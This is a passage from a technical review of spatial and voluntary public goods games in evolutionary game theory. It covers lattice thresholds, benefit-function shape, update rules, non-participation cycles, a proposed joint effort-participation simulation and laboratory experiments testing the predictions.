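- The variant occupies one place in each of its five groups.
- On average, one of its three other neighbours is a variant too, which adds a place in the group that the first variant organises.
- The group organised by that second variant contains the second variant and, on average, one more, which adds two places.

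That makes eight places. A resident competing for the same site has one variant in its groups, because both competitors belong to the group around the empty site. The difference is seven, compared with five in a well-mixed population. If the variant contributes slightly more than residents, its extra return is therefore 7*r*/25 per unit of extra cost, and effort rises when *r* exceeds 25/7, or about 3.57.

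For a general benefit *B* of the group's total effort and a cost *C* of one's own effort *x*, the equation is

d*x*/d*t* = *A*[(1 + 2/*n*)*B*′(*nx*) − *C*′(*x*)],

where *A* is positive for groups of four or more and sets the speed. Clustering thus acts like an increase of 2/*n* in the marginal benefit, which is 40 percent for groups of five. With linear returns the bracket is the same at every effort, so effort goes to its maximum if *r* is above *n*²/(*n* + 2) and to zero if it is below.

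Li, Wu and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each*, had derived the same threshold for full contributors and free riders. They assumed weak selection and asked when a single contributor is more likely to take over than it would be by chance. Simulations with 400 players and a million runs per setting closely matched this threshold. The two results coincide because a variant with almost the same effort as everyone else earns almost the same payoff, so selection is weak even when reproduction depends strongly on payoffs.

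Luo and colleagues checked their predictions by simulating 10,000 players on a 100 × 100 lattice whose opposite edges join. Efforts started close to a common value, and one newborn in a hundred changed its effort by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 10,000 generations, effort fell to zero when the return was below the threshold and rose from a low level to the maximum when the return was above it.

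### Curved returns on a lattice

With the previous section's saturating benefit and groups of five, the equation gives one stable effort, ln(14)/5 = 0.528, compared with 0.46 in a well-mixed population. This raises each player's net payoff from 8.54 to 8.76, a little under half of the way to the maximum possible when everyone makes the same effort. In the simulations, efforts clustered around the predicted value.

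For an S-shaped benefit, *b*/(1 + e^(−β(*T* − *T*₀))), where *T* is total effort, the outcome depends on the threshold *T*₀ at which half the benefit arrives. Here are three cases from Luo and colleagues' formula for groups of five, with steepness β = 5 and a benefit *b* of twice the cost of full effort:

| Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Effort settles at 0.16 from any start |
| 2.5 | Effort settles at 0.60 if it starts above 0.40, otherwise it falls to zero |
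| 4.7 | Effort rises to 1 if it starts above 0.84, otherwise it falls to zero |

The simulations reproduced all three patterns. The lattice has little effect here, since at a threshold of 2.5 a well-mixed population would settle at 0.58 if it started above 0.42. When the benefit is steep, an extra unit of effort is worth anything only within a narrow range of total effort, and a 40 percent bonus barely widens that range.

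None of these populations splits into high and low contributors, because cost is proportional to effort, as in the well-mixed saturating example.

Clustering and nonlinear returns can also work against each other. Li and colleagues let each further contributor in a group add slightly more than the last. As the number of neighbours grew, the return contributors needed first rose and then fell, so a moderate number was worst for them. Small neighbourhoods keep contributors together and large ones let the increasing returns build up, but moderate ones do neither well.

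### Steepness, threshold and the fronts between effort levels

*Impact of generalized benefit functions on the evolution of cooperation* (Chen, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2012) simulated the same S-shaped benefit on a 100 × 100 lattice with the Fermi rule. Each player started with a random effort between 0 and 1, and its total payoff came from five groups. Contributions were highest at an intermediate threshold and, if the cost was not too high, an intermediate steepness. As the cost rose, the best threshold fell and the best steepness rose.

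A calculation that ignores the lattice explains much of the effect of steepness. The steepest slope of the benefit curve is *b*β/4, so extra effort can raise a player's payoff only if the steepness β exceeds 4 times the cost-to-benefit ratio. At a ratio of 0.3, β must exceed 1.2, and in the simulations contributions died out at β = 1 but recovered at β = 2.

Chen and colleagues followed the spatial patterns at three values of the steepness, with a ratio of 0.1 and a threshold of 2.5. The last column gives the effort at which the slope equals the cost:

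| Steepness | What happened on the lattice | Effort where another unit stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | High contributors died out first, then the others, leaving only free riders | 0 |
| 1 | Free riders died out first, and several effort levels could persist together | 0.91 |
| 10 | Low contributors died out first, and one effort level eventually took over | 0.59 |

If the benefit function is nearly flat, contributing barely changes what a player receives. If it is nearly a step, contributing beyond the threshold adds almost nothing. Effort well beyond the threshold raises the benefit noticeably only when the slope is moderate.

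Further simulations started with stripes of players making efforts of 0.1, 0.55 and 1. At a steepness of 1, both higher levels invaded the lowest, but the border between 0.55 and 1 was ragged and fluctuated because the larger benefit and larger cost of full effort nearly cancelled out. At a steepness of 10, the middle level beat both others, and its borders were smooth. It advanced quickly against 0.1, whose groups missed the threshold, and slowly against 1, whose groups reached it but used more effort than needed. In general, the winner at high steepness was the lowest effort that reached the threshold when everyone in a group made it.

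Chen and colleagues contrast their results with well-mixed populations, where earlier work had found that steepness mattered little. The slope calculation suggests that steepness also matters there when effort is graded, so the lattice is probably not the main reason for its effect. Chen and colleagues also tried a benefit function that becomes linear as steepness falls to zero. At a ratio of 0.1, contributions were then highest at the lowest steepness. This is unsurprising, because a nearly linear benefit at that ratio returns to contributors almost twice what they put in, so there is no dilemma.

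### When unequal contributions hurt and when they help

Small and large contributors can also compete on a lattice that still contains free riders. In *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023) gave contributors different contribution sizes, and players copied a contributor's size along with the decision to contribute. Players used the Fermi rule with a noise of 0.1, earned their payoff only from the group centred on themselves, and never tried new sizes.

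In the first case, all contributors give the same amount. Under the Fermi rule, doubling everyone's contribution doubles every payoff gap, which has the same effect as halving the noise. On the square lattice, some noise helps contributors in this one-group version, so they do best with a contribution size of about 0.4, where they survive for *r* above about 4.3. This threshold rises to 4.58 for a size of 1 and about 4.8 for a size of 2.

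When contributions of 0.5, 1 and 2 competed, larger contributors sometimes survived where they could not have survived alone. At *r* = 4.77, a cluster of players who contributed 2 died out when surrounded only by free riders, but survived next to players who contributed 0.5. Flores and colleagues call this parasitism, because the larger contributors live off the smaller ones and reduce their number. When initial contributions could be anywhere between 0.4 and 5, the population had fewer contributors for *r* between about 4.4 and 5 than one in which all contributors gave 0.4. Results also varied widely from run to run.

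This finding has two limitations. Flores and colleagues counted contributors rather than the total contributed, and fewer players who each contribute more may still produce a larger pool. The finding also depends on each player's payoff coming from only one group. On the triangular lattice, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, less noise always helped, larger contributors took over and diversity did no harm. They expect the same on every regular lattice if payoffs come from all the overlapping groups.

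Other studies found that unequal contributions help cooperation. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Heterogeneous Investments on the Evolution of Cooperation*, drew contributions at random around an average of 1 on a 200 × 200 lattice, also with one-group payoffs and a noise of 0.1. Contributors survived at lower return factors when the range of contributions was wider. The benefit was smaller when players copied contribution sizes along with strategies, because the sizes then became nearly equal. In one run at *r* = 5.2, they started between 0.2 and 1.8 and ended between 1.786 and 1.799.

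In Yuan and Xia (2014), *Role of Investment Heterogeneity in the Cooperation on Spatial Public Goods Game*, contributors put more into groups that contain more contributors. From a random start, contributions normally fall while scattered contributors lose to free riders, and rise again only if the survivors form clusters. The conditional rule shortened or removed this initial decline. In a run that began with a stripe of contributors at *r* = 3, they died out when they put the same amount into every group but persisted under the conditional rule.

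| Study | What is unequal | Do players copy the amount? | Comparison case | Effect on the number of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues | Size of each player's contribution | Yes | Everyone pays the best size, 0.4 | Lower on the square lattice, unchanged on the triangular one |
| Huang and colleagues, first version | Size of each player's contribution | No | Everyone pays 1 | Higher |
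| Huang and colleagues, second version | Size of each player's contribution | Yes | Everyone pays 1 | Higher, but by less |
| Yuan and Xia | What one player pays into different groups | All contributors follow the same rule | Equal payments to all groups | Higher on both lattices |

Much of the disagreement thus comes from what each study compares its mixture with. A range of contributions around 1 that includes 0.4 lowers the critical return because contributors who give 0.4 survive more easily. Flores and colleagues, who make the same point about Huang and colleagues' result, found in their simulations that the mixture had more contributors than a population whose contributors all gave 2 whenever *r* was below 5. Yuan and Xia's result has a different cause, since their contributors direct money away from free riders.

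Inequality can also come from a player's position in a network. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) reviews simulations in which some players have many more neighbours than others. When each contributor divided one fixed sum among all their groups, contributors survived at a return of about 0.3 times the group size, less than half of what they needed on lattices. The advantage over lattices was much smaller when each contributor contributed the full amount to every group.

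### What can mislead

**The update rule** can decide whether the lattice helps at all. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) derives the critical return for full contributors and free riders on any network under weak selection, with payoffs averaged over all groups. The method traces strategies back to common ancestors and accounts for loops in the network, which the pair approximation leaves out. For large regular lattices, the condition under death–birth updating simplifies to *r* > *n*²/(*n* + 2 + *t*), where *t* is the average number of neighbours that two adjacent players share. Under pairwise comparison, where a player compares payoffs with one neighbour by the Fermi rule, it becomes *r* > *n*.

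| Lattice | Group size | Pair approximation, death–birth | Exact, death–birth | Exact, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Square, four neighbours | 5 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Triangular | 7 | 5.44 | 4.45 | 7 |
| Square, eight neighbours | 9 | 7.36 | 5.79 | 9 |

The pair approximation is therefore accurate on the square lattice that Luo and colleagues simulated, but it overstates the threshold on networks that contain triangles. Under pairwise comparison, clustering brings no advantage because a player competes with a direct neighbour, who receives much of the benefit from that player's effort. Under death–birth updating, the competitors are two steps apart.

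The scale of competition between groups also matters. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulated graded investment in groups arranged along a line, which play against neighbouring groups and split or die out depending on the results. Players mix freely inside each group, so selection there favours low investment. Investment evolved to higher levels when groups competed locally than when they competed globally.

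Copying noise has a similar effect. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, studied random networks with four neighbours per player, one-group payoffs and the Fermi rule. Without noise, contributors survived above *r* = 2.5, but this threshold approached 5 as noise became heavy. At *r* = 2.5, two extra contributors in a player's group exactly repay the player's own contribution.

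This has a consequence for graded effort that the simulations described here do not test. Copying under the Fermi rule depends on the noise relative to the payoff gap, and the gap between neighbours with efforts of 0.50 and 0.51 is a hundredth of the gap between a full contributor and a free rider. Copying between these neighbours is therefore almost random, even when the noise is low enough to make copying between fixed types precise. If effort changes only in small steps, the lattice should do little to sustain it under this rule, and effort should fall to zero whenever *r* is below about 5. The survival of clusters of full contributors at lower returns is not evidence that gradual evolution would produce them.

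Whether noise helps or hurts contributors also varies. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that on a square lattice an intermediate level of noise favours contributors most in two-player games, while in overlapping groups of five less noise is always better. Shared group membership links players who are not neighbours, as if the lattice had triangles. In the one-group simulations of Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, more noise could raise contributions, lower them, or do one and then the other, depending on *r*, whether some players were more influential than others, and whether everyone updated at once. Perc and colleagues warn that simultaneous updating can produce spurious results, especially when noise is low.

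Chen and colleagues added small errors to the copying of effort levels because a finite population cannot hold every level, so the result on a small lattice may depend on which levels the starting population happened to contain. Each error is at most a tenth of the difference between the two players' efforts, so errors shrink as neighbours become alike and cannot create variety in a uniform population, unlike the fixed-size mutations of Luo and colleagues. Flores and colleagues allowed neither errors nor mutations, so only effort levels present at the start could survive, which probably accounts for some of the variation between their runs.

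A type can die out by chance on a small lattice. Perc and colleagues recommend between 200 and 1,600 players per side and between 10,000 and a million updates per player, depending on how close the population is to losing a type. Luo, Chen and Flores and their respective colleagues all used 100 players per side, although Chen and colleagues report the same results on larger lattices.

Takiguchi and Nemoto give an example in which population size changes the final state. Without noise and with *r* above 5, a lone free rider out-earns its neighbours and converts one of them. The resulting pair earns less than the contributors around it, so one of the two switches back. These clusters move through the network and merge when they meet. In a finite population they merge until one cluster is left, while in an infinite population some never meet and free riders persist.

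With many effort levels, there is also a risk that a combination of strategies that forms slowly will never appear. Perc and colleagues suggest dividing the lattice into patches that each start with a different set of strategies, blocking copying across the borders until every patch has settled, and then letting the patches compete.

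## Staying out on a lattice

On a lattice where everyone has to take part, clustering protects cooperators only if the return factor is fairly high. If players can stay out, cooperators survive at much lower returns, because their clusters can grow into areas of non-participants while defectors invade them elsewhere. These results come from models with three fixed types. Nobody seems to have published a lattice model in which effort and participation both vary continuously, but one would be easy to build, and the payoff formulas already predict some of its behaviour.

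### Four phases

Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, placed cooperators, defectors and non-participants on square lattices with 400 to 2,000 players per side. Each player invites four neighbours to a game and earns a payoff only from that game. Non-participants earn 1, as does anyone who is the only participant in a game. A randomly chosen player then compares payoffs with a random neighbour and copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability given by a Fermi rule with a noise of 0.1. The rule includes a switching cost of 0.1, so copying is more likely than not only if the neighbour's payoff is more than 0.1 above the player's own.

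Without non-participants, cooperators die out below *r* = 4.526. With them, the outcome depends on *r* as follows:

- Below 2, only non-participants survive, because even a group of cooperators earns less than the exit payoff.
- Between 2 and 4.6005, all three types coexist in waves that travel across the lattice.
- Above 4.6005, non-participants die out and the game becomes compulsory again, with cooperators and defectors living side by side.

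The option to stay out therefore lowers the return cooperators need, from about 4.5 to 2. As *r* rises within the middle range, the share of cooperators changes little, while the shares of the other two types change a lot.

In a fourth phase, at still higher returns, defectors disappear as well. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that in the compulsory game, when players add up payoffs from all five overlapping groups, cooperators survive above *r* = 3.74 and eliminate defectors above 5.49. Between 5 and 5.49, contributors get back more than they put in, but defectors persist because they still earn more than the cooperators in their own group.

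Hauert (2005), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, shows snapshots of all four phases on a lattice with eight neighbours per player, random groups of five from each neighbourhood, and proportional imitation:

| Return factor (*r*) | Generations so far | What the lattice looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | About 50 | Nearly all non-participants, with a few isolated cooperators and defectors who find no partners |
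| 2.5 | About 1,000 | All three types in travelling waves |
| 3.3 | About 1,000 | Clusters of cooperators among defectors, with no non-participants |
| 3.7 | About 5,000 | Cooperators nearly everywhere, with the last defectors typically gone after 20,000 to 30,000 generations |

In this version, non-participants vanish when *r* is above 3.01, and defectors vanish when it is above 3.68. Hauert acknowledges that the first snapshot breaks the rule that the exit payoff must be below *r* − 1.

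### How non-participants protect a cluster

Take a cooperator at the edge of a cluster, with *r* = 2.5 and an exit payoff of 1. The cooperator's payoff depends on who occupies the sites outside the cluster:

| Cooperating neighbours | Other neighbours all defect | Other neighbours all stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

A cooperator next to defectors needs many cooperating neighbours to earn much, so clusters of cooperators with ragged edges break up. But a cooperator next to non-participants earns 1.50 with just one cooperating neighbour, more than the 1 that non-participants earn. Clusters of any shape can therefore expand where they border non-participants.

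Meanwhile, non-participants spread into areas that defectors have already exploited, because defectors there earn less than neighbouring non-participants. A defector whose neighbours all defect earns nothing, and one with a single cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones earns only 0.50. Each type replaces one of the others and is replaced by the third, which produces the travelling waves.

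Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, distinguish two ways that non-participants protect clusters of cooperators. Non-participants occupy sites along a cluster's border that defectors could otherwise use, and they make groups smaller, sometimes small enough that a contributor gets back at least what they put in.

In one of Hauert's simulations at *r* = 3.8, defectors surround the clusters of cooperators and non-participants surround the defectors. Cooperators survive because they occasionally break through the ring of defectors and spread into the non-participants beyond it. Without non-participants, cooperators would die out at these settings. If players instead always copy their best-earning neighbour, cooperators survive at *r* = 3.8 without non-participants, who soon disappear.

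### What happens at the thresholds

Szabó and Hauert found that cooperators in the compulsory game and non-participants in the optional game die out in the same way. Near the threshold, the declining type survives in isolated colonies that move, split, merge and sometimes vanish. Once the last colony vanishes, the type cannot return. Physicists call this kind of transition directed percolation. The same transition occurs in a simple epidemic model in which each infected site may infect its neighbours or recover.

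Near the threshold, the share of the declining type in every system of this class is proportional to the same power of the distance from the threshold. Szabó and Hauert measured powers of 0.55 for cooperators and 0.58 for non-participants. With a power of 0.58, halving the distance removes about a third of the remaining non-participants. The two measurements are close even though cooperators leave behind only defectors when they die out, while non-participants leave behind a changing mixture of cooperators and defectors.

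The transition at *r* = 2 is different. As *r* falls towards 2, the share of defectors shrinks in proportion to *r* − 2, and cooperators and non-participants each approach half of the population. Their patches roughly double in width each time *r* − 2 halves. The shares of both types also fluctuate much more, as in the Ising model of magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. A tiny number of defectors maintains this pattern by opening gaps in the cooperators' patches, which non-participants then fill.

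Simulations on small lattices can give the wrong phase because a rare type can die out by chance. If the few defectors near *r* = 2 die out, cooperators take over the lattice. According to EvoLudo's *Phase transitions and diverging fluctuations*, non-participants can also disappear by chance below their threshold. Cooperators and defectors then often coexist, but with far fewer cooperators than if even a tiny share of non-participants had survived. *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games* (2024) starts from the same optional game and proposes mutation as a remedy, since it can restore a type that has died out.

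### The number of neighbours

Hauert and Szabó compared lattices with four, six and eight neighbours per player, where each game includes the whole neighbourhood. The exit payoff is 0.8, and players copy neighbours who have higher payoffs with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

| Neighbours | Cooperators survive above, compulsory | Cooperators survive above, optional | Non-participants vanish above | Defectors vanish above |
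|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2.75 | 1.8 | 3.15 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 3.265 | 2.03 | 3.7 | 4.725 |

Larger groups make cooperation harder in the compulsory game, but the option to stay out removes most of this difference. It lowers the return needed for cooperation by more as groups grow, by 0.6, 0.95 and 1.235. Hauert and Szabó list 1.35 for six neighbours and conclude that this lattice benefits most. That figure appears to be a mistake, because it is the difference between 3.15 and 1.8, which are both thresholds of the optional game.

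With four and six neighbours, the three types coexist from *r* = 1.8, which is 1 plus the exit payoff of 0.8. In a well-mixed population, everyone ends up staying out when *r* is 2 or less. Clustering removes the requirement that *r* exceed 2. Szabó and Hauert's threshold of 2 matches the well-mixed one only because their exit payoff is 1.

The copying rule and the way players add up payoffs matter as much as the lattice. With four neighbours, cooperators in the compulsory game need a return of 2.4 here but 4.526 in the 2002 version, where copying is noisier and each payoff comes from a single game.

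Cooperation raises payoffs only slightly while all three types coexist. In groups of five or more, the average payoff stays very close to the exit payoff, as it does over the cycles in a well-mixed population. In games between pairs on a square lattice with eight neighbours, the average payoff falls below the exit payoff, so players would be better off on average if nobody could play.

In *Spatial evolutionary public goods game on complete graph and dense complex networks*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2015) studied the opposite extreme, in which every player is connected to every other. Everyone stays out if the return is low, and everyone defects if it is high. Cooperators become dominant only when players have fewer neighbours.

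### Symmetric patterns

If all players update at once and copy their best-earning neighbour, there is no randomness, so a symmetric starting pattern stays symmetric. Hauert (2003), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, starts with a block of nine non-participants inside a ring of defectors, with cooperators everywhere else. After 300 generations the lattice looks like a Persian carpet, and the pattern keeps changing as the three types replace one another.

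Such patterns appear on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours. Hauert found none with three neighbours, and none in the linear game when everyone had to take part. Hauert and Szabó recommend the patterns mainly as entertainment. They illustrate the cycle, but are a poor guide to populations in which players update at different times or make mistakes.

### Random absence is not enough

Non-participants protect cooperators partly because of where they are. Chen and Szolnoki (2016), in *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games*, tested what happens when absence is random instead. Cooperators and defectors all join each game with the same fixed probability *p*, and a cooperator who turns up alone keeps the return. In a well-mixed population, the average payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors is then

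(*r*/*N*)[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ] − *p*.

This is positive if *p* is below a critical value, which is 0.593 for *N* = 5 and *r* = 3. At that value, games with at least one participant have *r* participants on average. Cooperators take over below it and defectors above it.

The critical value in Chen and Szolnoki's lattice simulations was about 0.6, the same as in a well-mixed population with the same parameters. This surprised them because clusters normally help cooperators.

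Random gaps appear as often beside defectors as beside cooperators. No third type can spread through areas where defectors have no cooperators left to exploit and then be replaced by cooperators.

Second, players on this lattice compete with their direct neighbours, who also benefit from their contributions. Clustering therefore brings no advantage in the compulsory game if payoffs influence copying only weakly, and extending Wang and Su's method to random absence gives the same result. The outcome then depends only on the return on a player's own contribution, as it does in a well-mixed population. This result is only approximate when payoffs influence copying more strongly, as they did in these simulations. Clusters can help at moderate noise if everyone takes part, but random absence adds chance variation to payoffs, which probably weakens that advantage.

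Chen and Szolnoki then added a wealth condition. Players start with an endowment, add their payoffs to it and pay a fee for each game they join. Anyone whose wealth falls below a threshold may not take part. For participation probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the share of cooperators first rises with the fee and then falls:

- With a low fee, everyone stays qualified long enough for defectors to wipe out the cooperators. The defectors then lose their own wealth, because nobody is left to exploit.
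- With an intermediate fee, defectors soon become too poor to play. So do cooperators near them, but those deep inside a cluster earn enough to stay in. The disqualified cooperators at the edge form a shield, because defectors can no longer reach anyone who contributes.
- With a high fee, everyone becomes too poor to play. Payoffs no longer differ, and chance decides which type takes over.

The wealth condition thus puts inactive players along the border of a cluster, where they are useful. It has no effect if players start out rich, because then nobody is disqualified.

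### When players can move

In *Coupled dynamics of mobility and pattern formation in optional public goods games*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2012) left some lattice sites empty and let players move into them. Participants move at random with a small probability, and are more likely to leave after losing money. Players have up to eight neighbours, and the exit payoff is 1.

Movement helps cooperators when the lattice is sparse and players move rarely. At *r* = 2.5, if players move randomly in 1 percent of steps, nearly everyone cooperates when players occupy about 28 percent of the sites. Exploited cooperators leave, and the defectors they leave behind earn less than non-participants. If players move in 10 percent of steps, the share of cooperators peaks at 86 percent, at a density of about 10 percent.

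Crowding and faster movement both bring defectors into contact with more clusters, and both let non-participants survive at higher returns. Non-participants vanish at an *r* of about 4 when 30 percent of sites are occupied and at about 6.5 when 80 percent are.

Results for pairwise games are also mixed. *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma* (2019) finds that the cycle of three types is fragile on a full lattice, and that empty sites and movement can restore it. However, *Risk and interaction aversion* (2017) points out that too much movement threatens the coexistence of the three types in ordinary rock–paper–scissors games.

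### The closest model to graded effort and participation

*Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention* (Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to putting the (*c*, *p*) model on a lattice. Each of 10,404 players either cooperates or defects and has one of nine probabilities of staying out, from 0 to 1. Players copy both traits together from a neighbour who earned more.

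This version sustained more cooperation than either the compulsory game or the game with three types. Partial participation limited cooperators' losses before they formed clusters. Players who never took part disappeared under most settings. The population usually kept only two or three of the nine probabilities.

Unlike the (*c*, *p*) model, this model has all-or-nothing effort and no exploration, and its games have only two players, so staying out cannot make a group smaller. It therefore cannot show whether effort and participation drive each other in cycles. Zhong and colleagues named continuous strategies as a subject for future work.

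### How to build the joint model

A lattice version needs few changes to the simulation of Sasaki and colleagues:

1. Place 10,000 players on a 100 × 100 lattice with opposite edges joined. Give each an effort *c* and a participation rate *p*, and set *r* = 3 and σ = 1.
2. Let every player organise a game with their four neighbours, so that each player receives five invitations. Players decide separately for each game, joining with their own probability *p*. Participants share the pool as in the well-mixed model, and anyone who stays out or turns up alone earns 1. A player's payoff is the average over the five games.
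3. Choose a player at random and let them copy both traits of a neighbour. Run one version with pairwise comparison under the Fermi rule and another with death–birth updating.
4. After each update, let the player explore with probability 0.001 by changing both traits with a standard deviation of 0.005. Reflect values that fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

The program should first pass two checks. With everyone's participation fixed at 1, effort under death–birth updating should rise only if *r* exceeds 3.57, as Luo and colleagues found. If the program draws partners and models from the whole population instead, it should reproduce the well-mixed loops.

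The payoff formulas predict where the balance point *Q* should lie if one slightly different variant at a time spreads through an otherwise uniform lattice. The figures below extend the calculation for random absence to both traits:

| Population | Effort rises if participation is below | Participation rises if effort is above | Efforts that lead to endless cycles at the balance participation rate |
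|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| Lattice, pairwise comparison | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| Lattice, death–birth | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Under pairwise comparison, the lattice should thus not change the loops. Under death–birth updating, effort keeps rising in larger groups, and more populations should cycle. A population that starts at (0.7, 0.7), for example, should cycle forever instead of ending with nobody taking part.

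In practice, a variant needs a long time to cross a large lattice, so different regions will have different strategies at the same moment. Three measurements would show whether the well-mixed results survive this:

1. **Loops in small blocks.** Divide the lattice into blocks of 10 × 10 players and follow participation-weighted effort and average participation in each. Cycles survive if the blocks keep circling *Q*. If they do so in step, the averages for the whole lattice will circle too. If they are out of step, the averages will hardly move, and the correlation between blocks at different distances will reveal travelling waves.
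2. **Covariance among players who meet.** Calculate the covariance of effort and participation within groups of five as well as across the lattice. Copying makes neighbours alike, so the lattice could contain patches of keen contributors who rarely join and patches of free riders who often do. The overall covariance would then be negative even if it were close to zero within each group, where it affects payoffs. Diversity of the well-mixed kind survives if the covariance within groups stays negative while both traits spread out more than they do in a control run where copying ignores payoffs.
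3. **Time between collapses.** Record every occasion when the variance of effort across the lattice falls by 90 percent from its latest peak, and repeat the runs with 200 and 400 players per side. A region that loses its high contributors may get them back from its neighbours. If the time between collapses keeps growing with the size of the lattice, collapse is an effect of small populations. If it levels off, a local collapse can spread, and the cycle of diversification and collapse survives in space. Well-mixed runs with the same numbers of players are a necessary comparison, because chance triggers the collapse there too.

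## Testing the models against people

Four predictions follow from the models, and an experimenter can check each of them:

- If players can stay out, the most common type changes in a fixed order: defectors follow cooperators, non-participants follow defectors, and cooperators follow non-participants.
- Volunteers contribute more when fewer of them share a pool with a fixed return factor.
- Where high and low contributors coexist, the high contributors join less often.
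- When everyone has to take part, people who copy high earners end up contributing less.

Experiments support the models' predictions about the order of the cycle and the damage done by copying high earners. The evidence on who stays out is mixed, and the experiments below test the effect of small groups only indirectly.

### Cycles among students

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, ran the closest test of the three-type game. Semmann's dissertation, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), gives the details. In the experiment, 280 biology students played 57 rounds in 20 groups of 14. In each round, a computer invited six of the 14, who could either take 1.25 euros or join a game. Those who joined then contributed 1.25 euros or nothing, without knowing how many others had joined. The computer multiplied the pool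 by 3.6 and divided it among the participants. In the model's notation, *N* = 6, *r* = 3.6 and σ = 1.

In the first seven rounds, players saw invented decisions in which most others seemed to cooperate, defect or stay out, depending on the condition. In round eight, the most common choice in each of the three conditions was the one the model predicts. For example, most players who had seen a majority of defectors stayed out. Players then saw real decisions for 50 rounds. When the most common choice changed, it changed to the predicted one significantly more often than to the other alternative.

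The average shares and payoffs were close to the model's, but not equal to them:

| | Model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | At least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among participants | 38% | 43% |
| Average payoff of defectors | €1.25 | €1.46 |
| Average payoff of cooperators | €1.25 | €1.32 |

Participants thus earned about 1.40 euros on average, more than the exit payoff. With 33 percent staying out, the formula for the defector's advantage gives defectors 0.14 euros more than cooperators, which matches the table. Under the replicator equation, a lasting gap would reduce the cooperators' share of participants, but this share stayed at 43 to 44 percent over the last 30 rounds. The cooperators' average payoff has a standard error of 0.09 euros, though, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

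The order of the types does not show how players chose, because picking the best reply to the previous round would produce the same order as copying high earners. In the groups that saw mostly non-participants, there were few cooperators to copy, so at least some players probably worked out for themselves that cooperating had become worthwhile. The students could not vary their effort, so the experiment is evidence for cycles between types but not for cycles in effort.

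### Do smaller groups contribute more?

In the models, contributions recover in small groups because each participant gets back *r*/*S* of their own contribution. In Semmann and colleagues' groups, cooperators followed non-participants, which is indirect evidence for this. A direct test would hold the return factor fixed and record how much people contribute at different levels of participation.

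In *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game*, Boun My and Chalvignac recorded both joining and amounts, but they changed the incentive. They put 135 students into 27 fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every student received 10 tokens and could put any number of them into a joint project. Nine groups had to take part. Players in nine others could receive 11 tokens for staying out, and players in the last nine could receive 16. Participants learned how many had joined before they chose an amount.

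Each token contributed to the project paid every participant 0.75 tokens, regardless of group size. A contributor therefore lost a quarter of each token whether the group had two members or five, so selfish players had no reason to contribute even in small groups. Boun My and Chalvignac considered a second version in which the individual return depended on group size, but they did not run it.

Because the individual return is fixed, the project also becomes less attractive as people leave. With an exit payoff of 16, joining pays more than staying out only if participants contribute more than 22 percent of their tokens in a group of five, 30 percent in a group of four and 48 percent in a group of three. Two participants cannot reach 16 even if they contribute everything. In the standard model, the effort needed to make joining worthwhile is the same at every group size.

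| | Everyone takes part | Exit payoff 11 | Exit payoff 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to stay out | None | 3.5% | 16% |
| Average contribution, whole group | 43% | 33% | 35% |
| Change from the first ten rounds to the last ten | −22% | −25% | −16% |

The higher exit payoff slowed the decline in contributions but did not raise their average. Among participants, excluding the first and last three rounds, contributions rose by 3 percent with an exit payoff of 16 and fell by 14 percent when everyone had to take part. The evidence is weak because there were only nine groups per condition and the difference in trends between groups had a p-value of 0.08.

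### Do high contributors join less often?

In the (*c*, *p*) model, a mixed population settles near the balance point only if effort and participation covary negatively. Boun My and Chalvignac's data offer some support for a negative relationship. In a third of the groups with an exit payoff of 16, players who had contributed more than the group average left first. The remaining players earned little, so they either left too or raised their contributions, and the players who had left came back.

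Boun My and Chalvignac do not report a correlation between how much players contributed and how often they joined. The high contributors also returned when conditions improved, so they were reacting to their partners. In the model, a player's participation rate is a trait that changes only when the player copies someone or explores.

By contrast, Boun My and Chalvignac describe a 1984 experiment by Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons in which cooperators were no more likely to leave than defectors, and often significantly less likely. Players first chose whether to cooperate and only then whether to leave. This order made it possible to observe whether those who left would have cooperated, which most designs cannot do.

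Nosenzo and Tufano (2017), in *The effect of voluntary participation on cooperation*, dealt with this problem by measuring cooperativeness separately. The figures here come from an earlier version, *Entry or Exit?* (2015). Players first faced a prisoner's dilemma, and Nosenzo and Tufano classified the 42 percent who would return a partner's cooperation as cooperators. Each player then received 20 tokens for a single public goods game with a new partner. Partners earned 60 points each if both contributed nothing and 80 each if both contributed everything.

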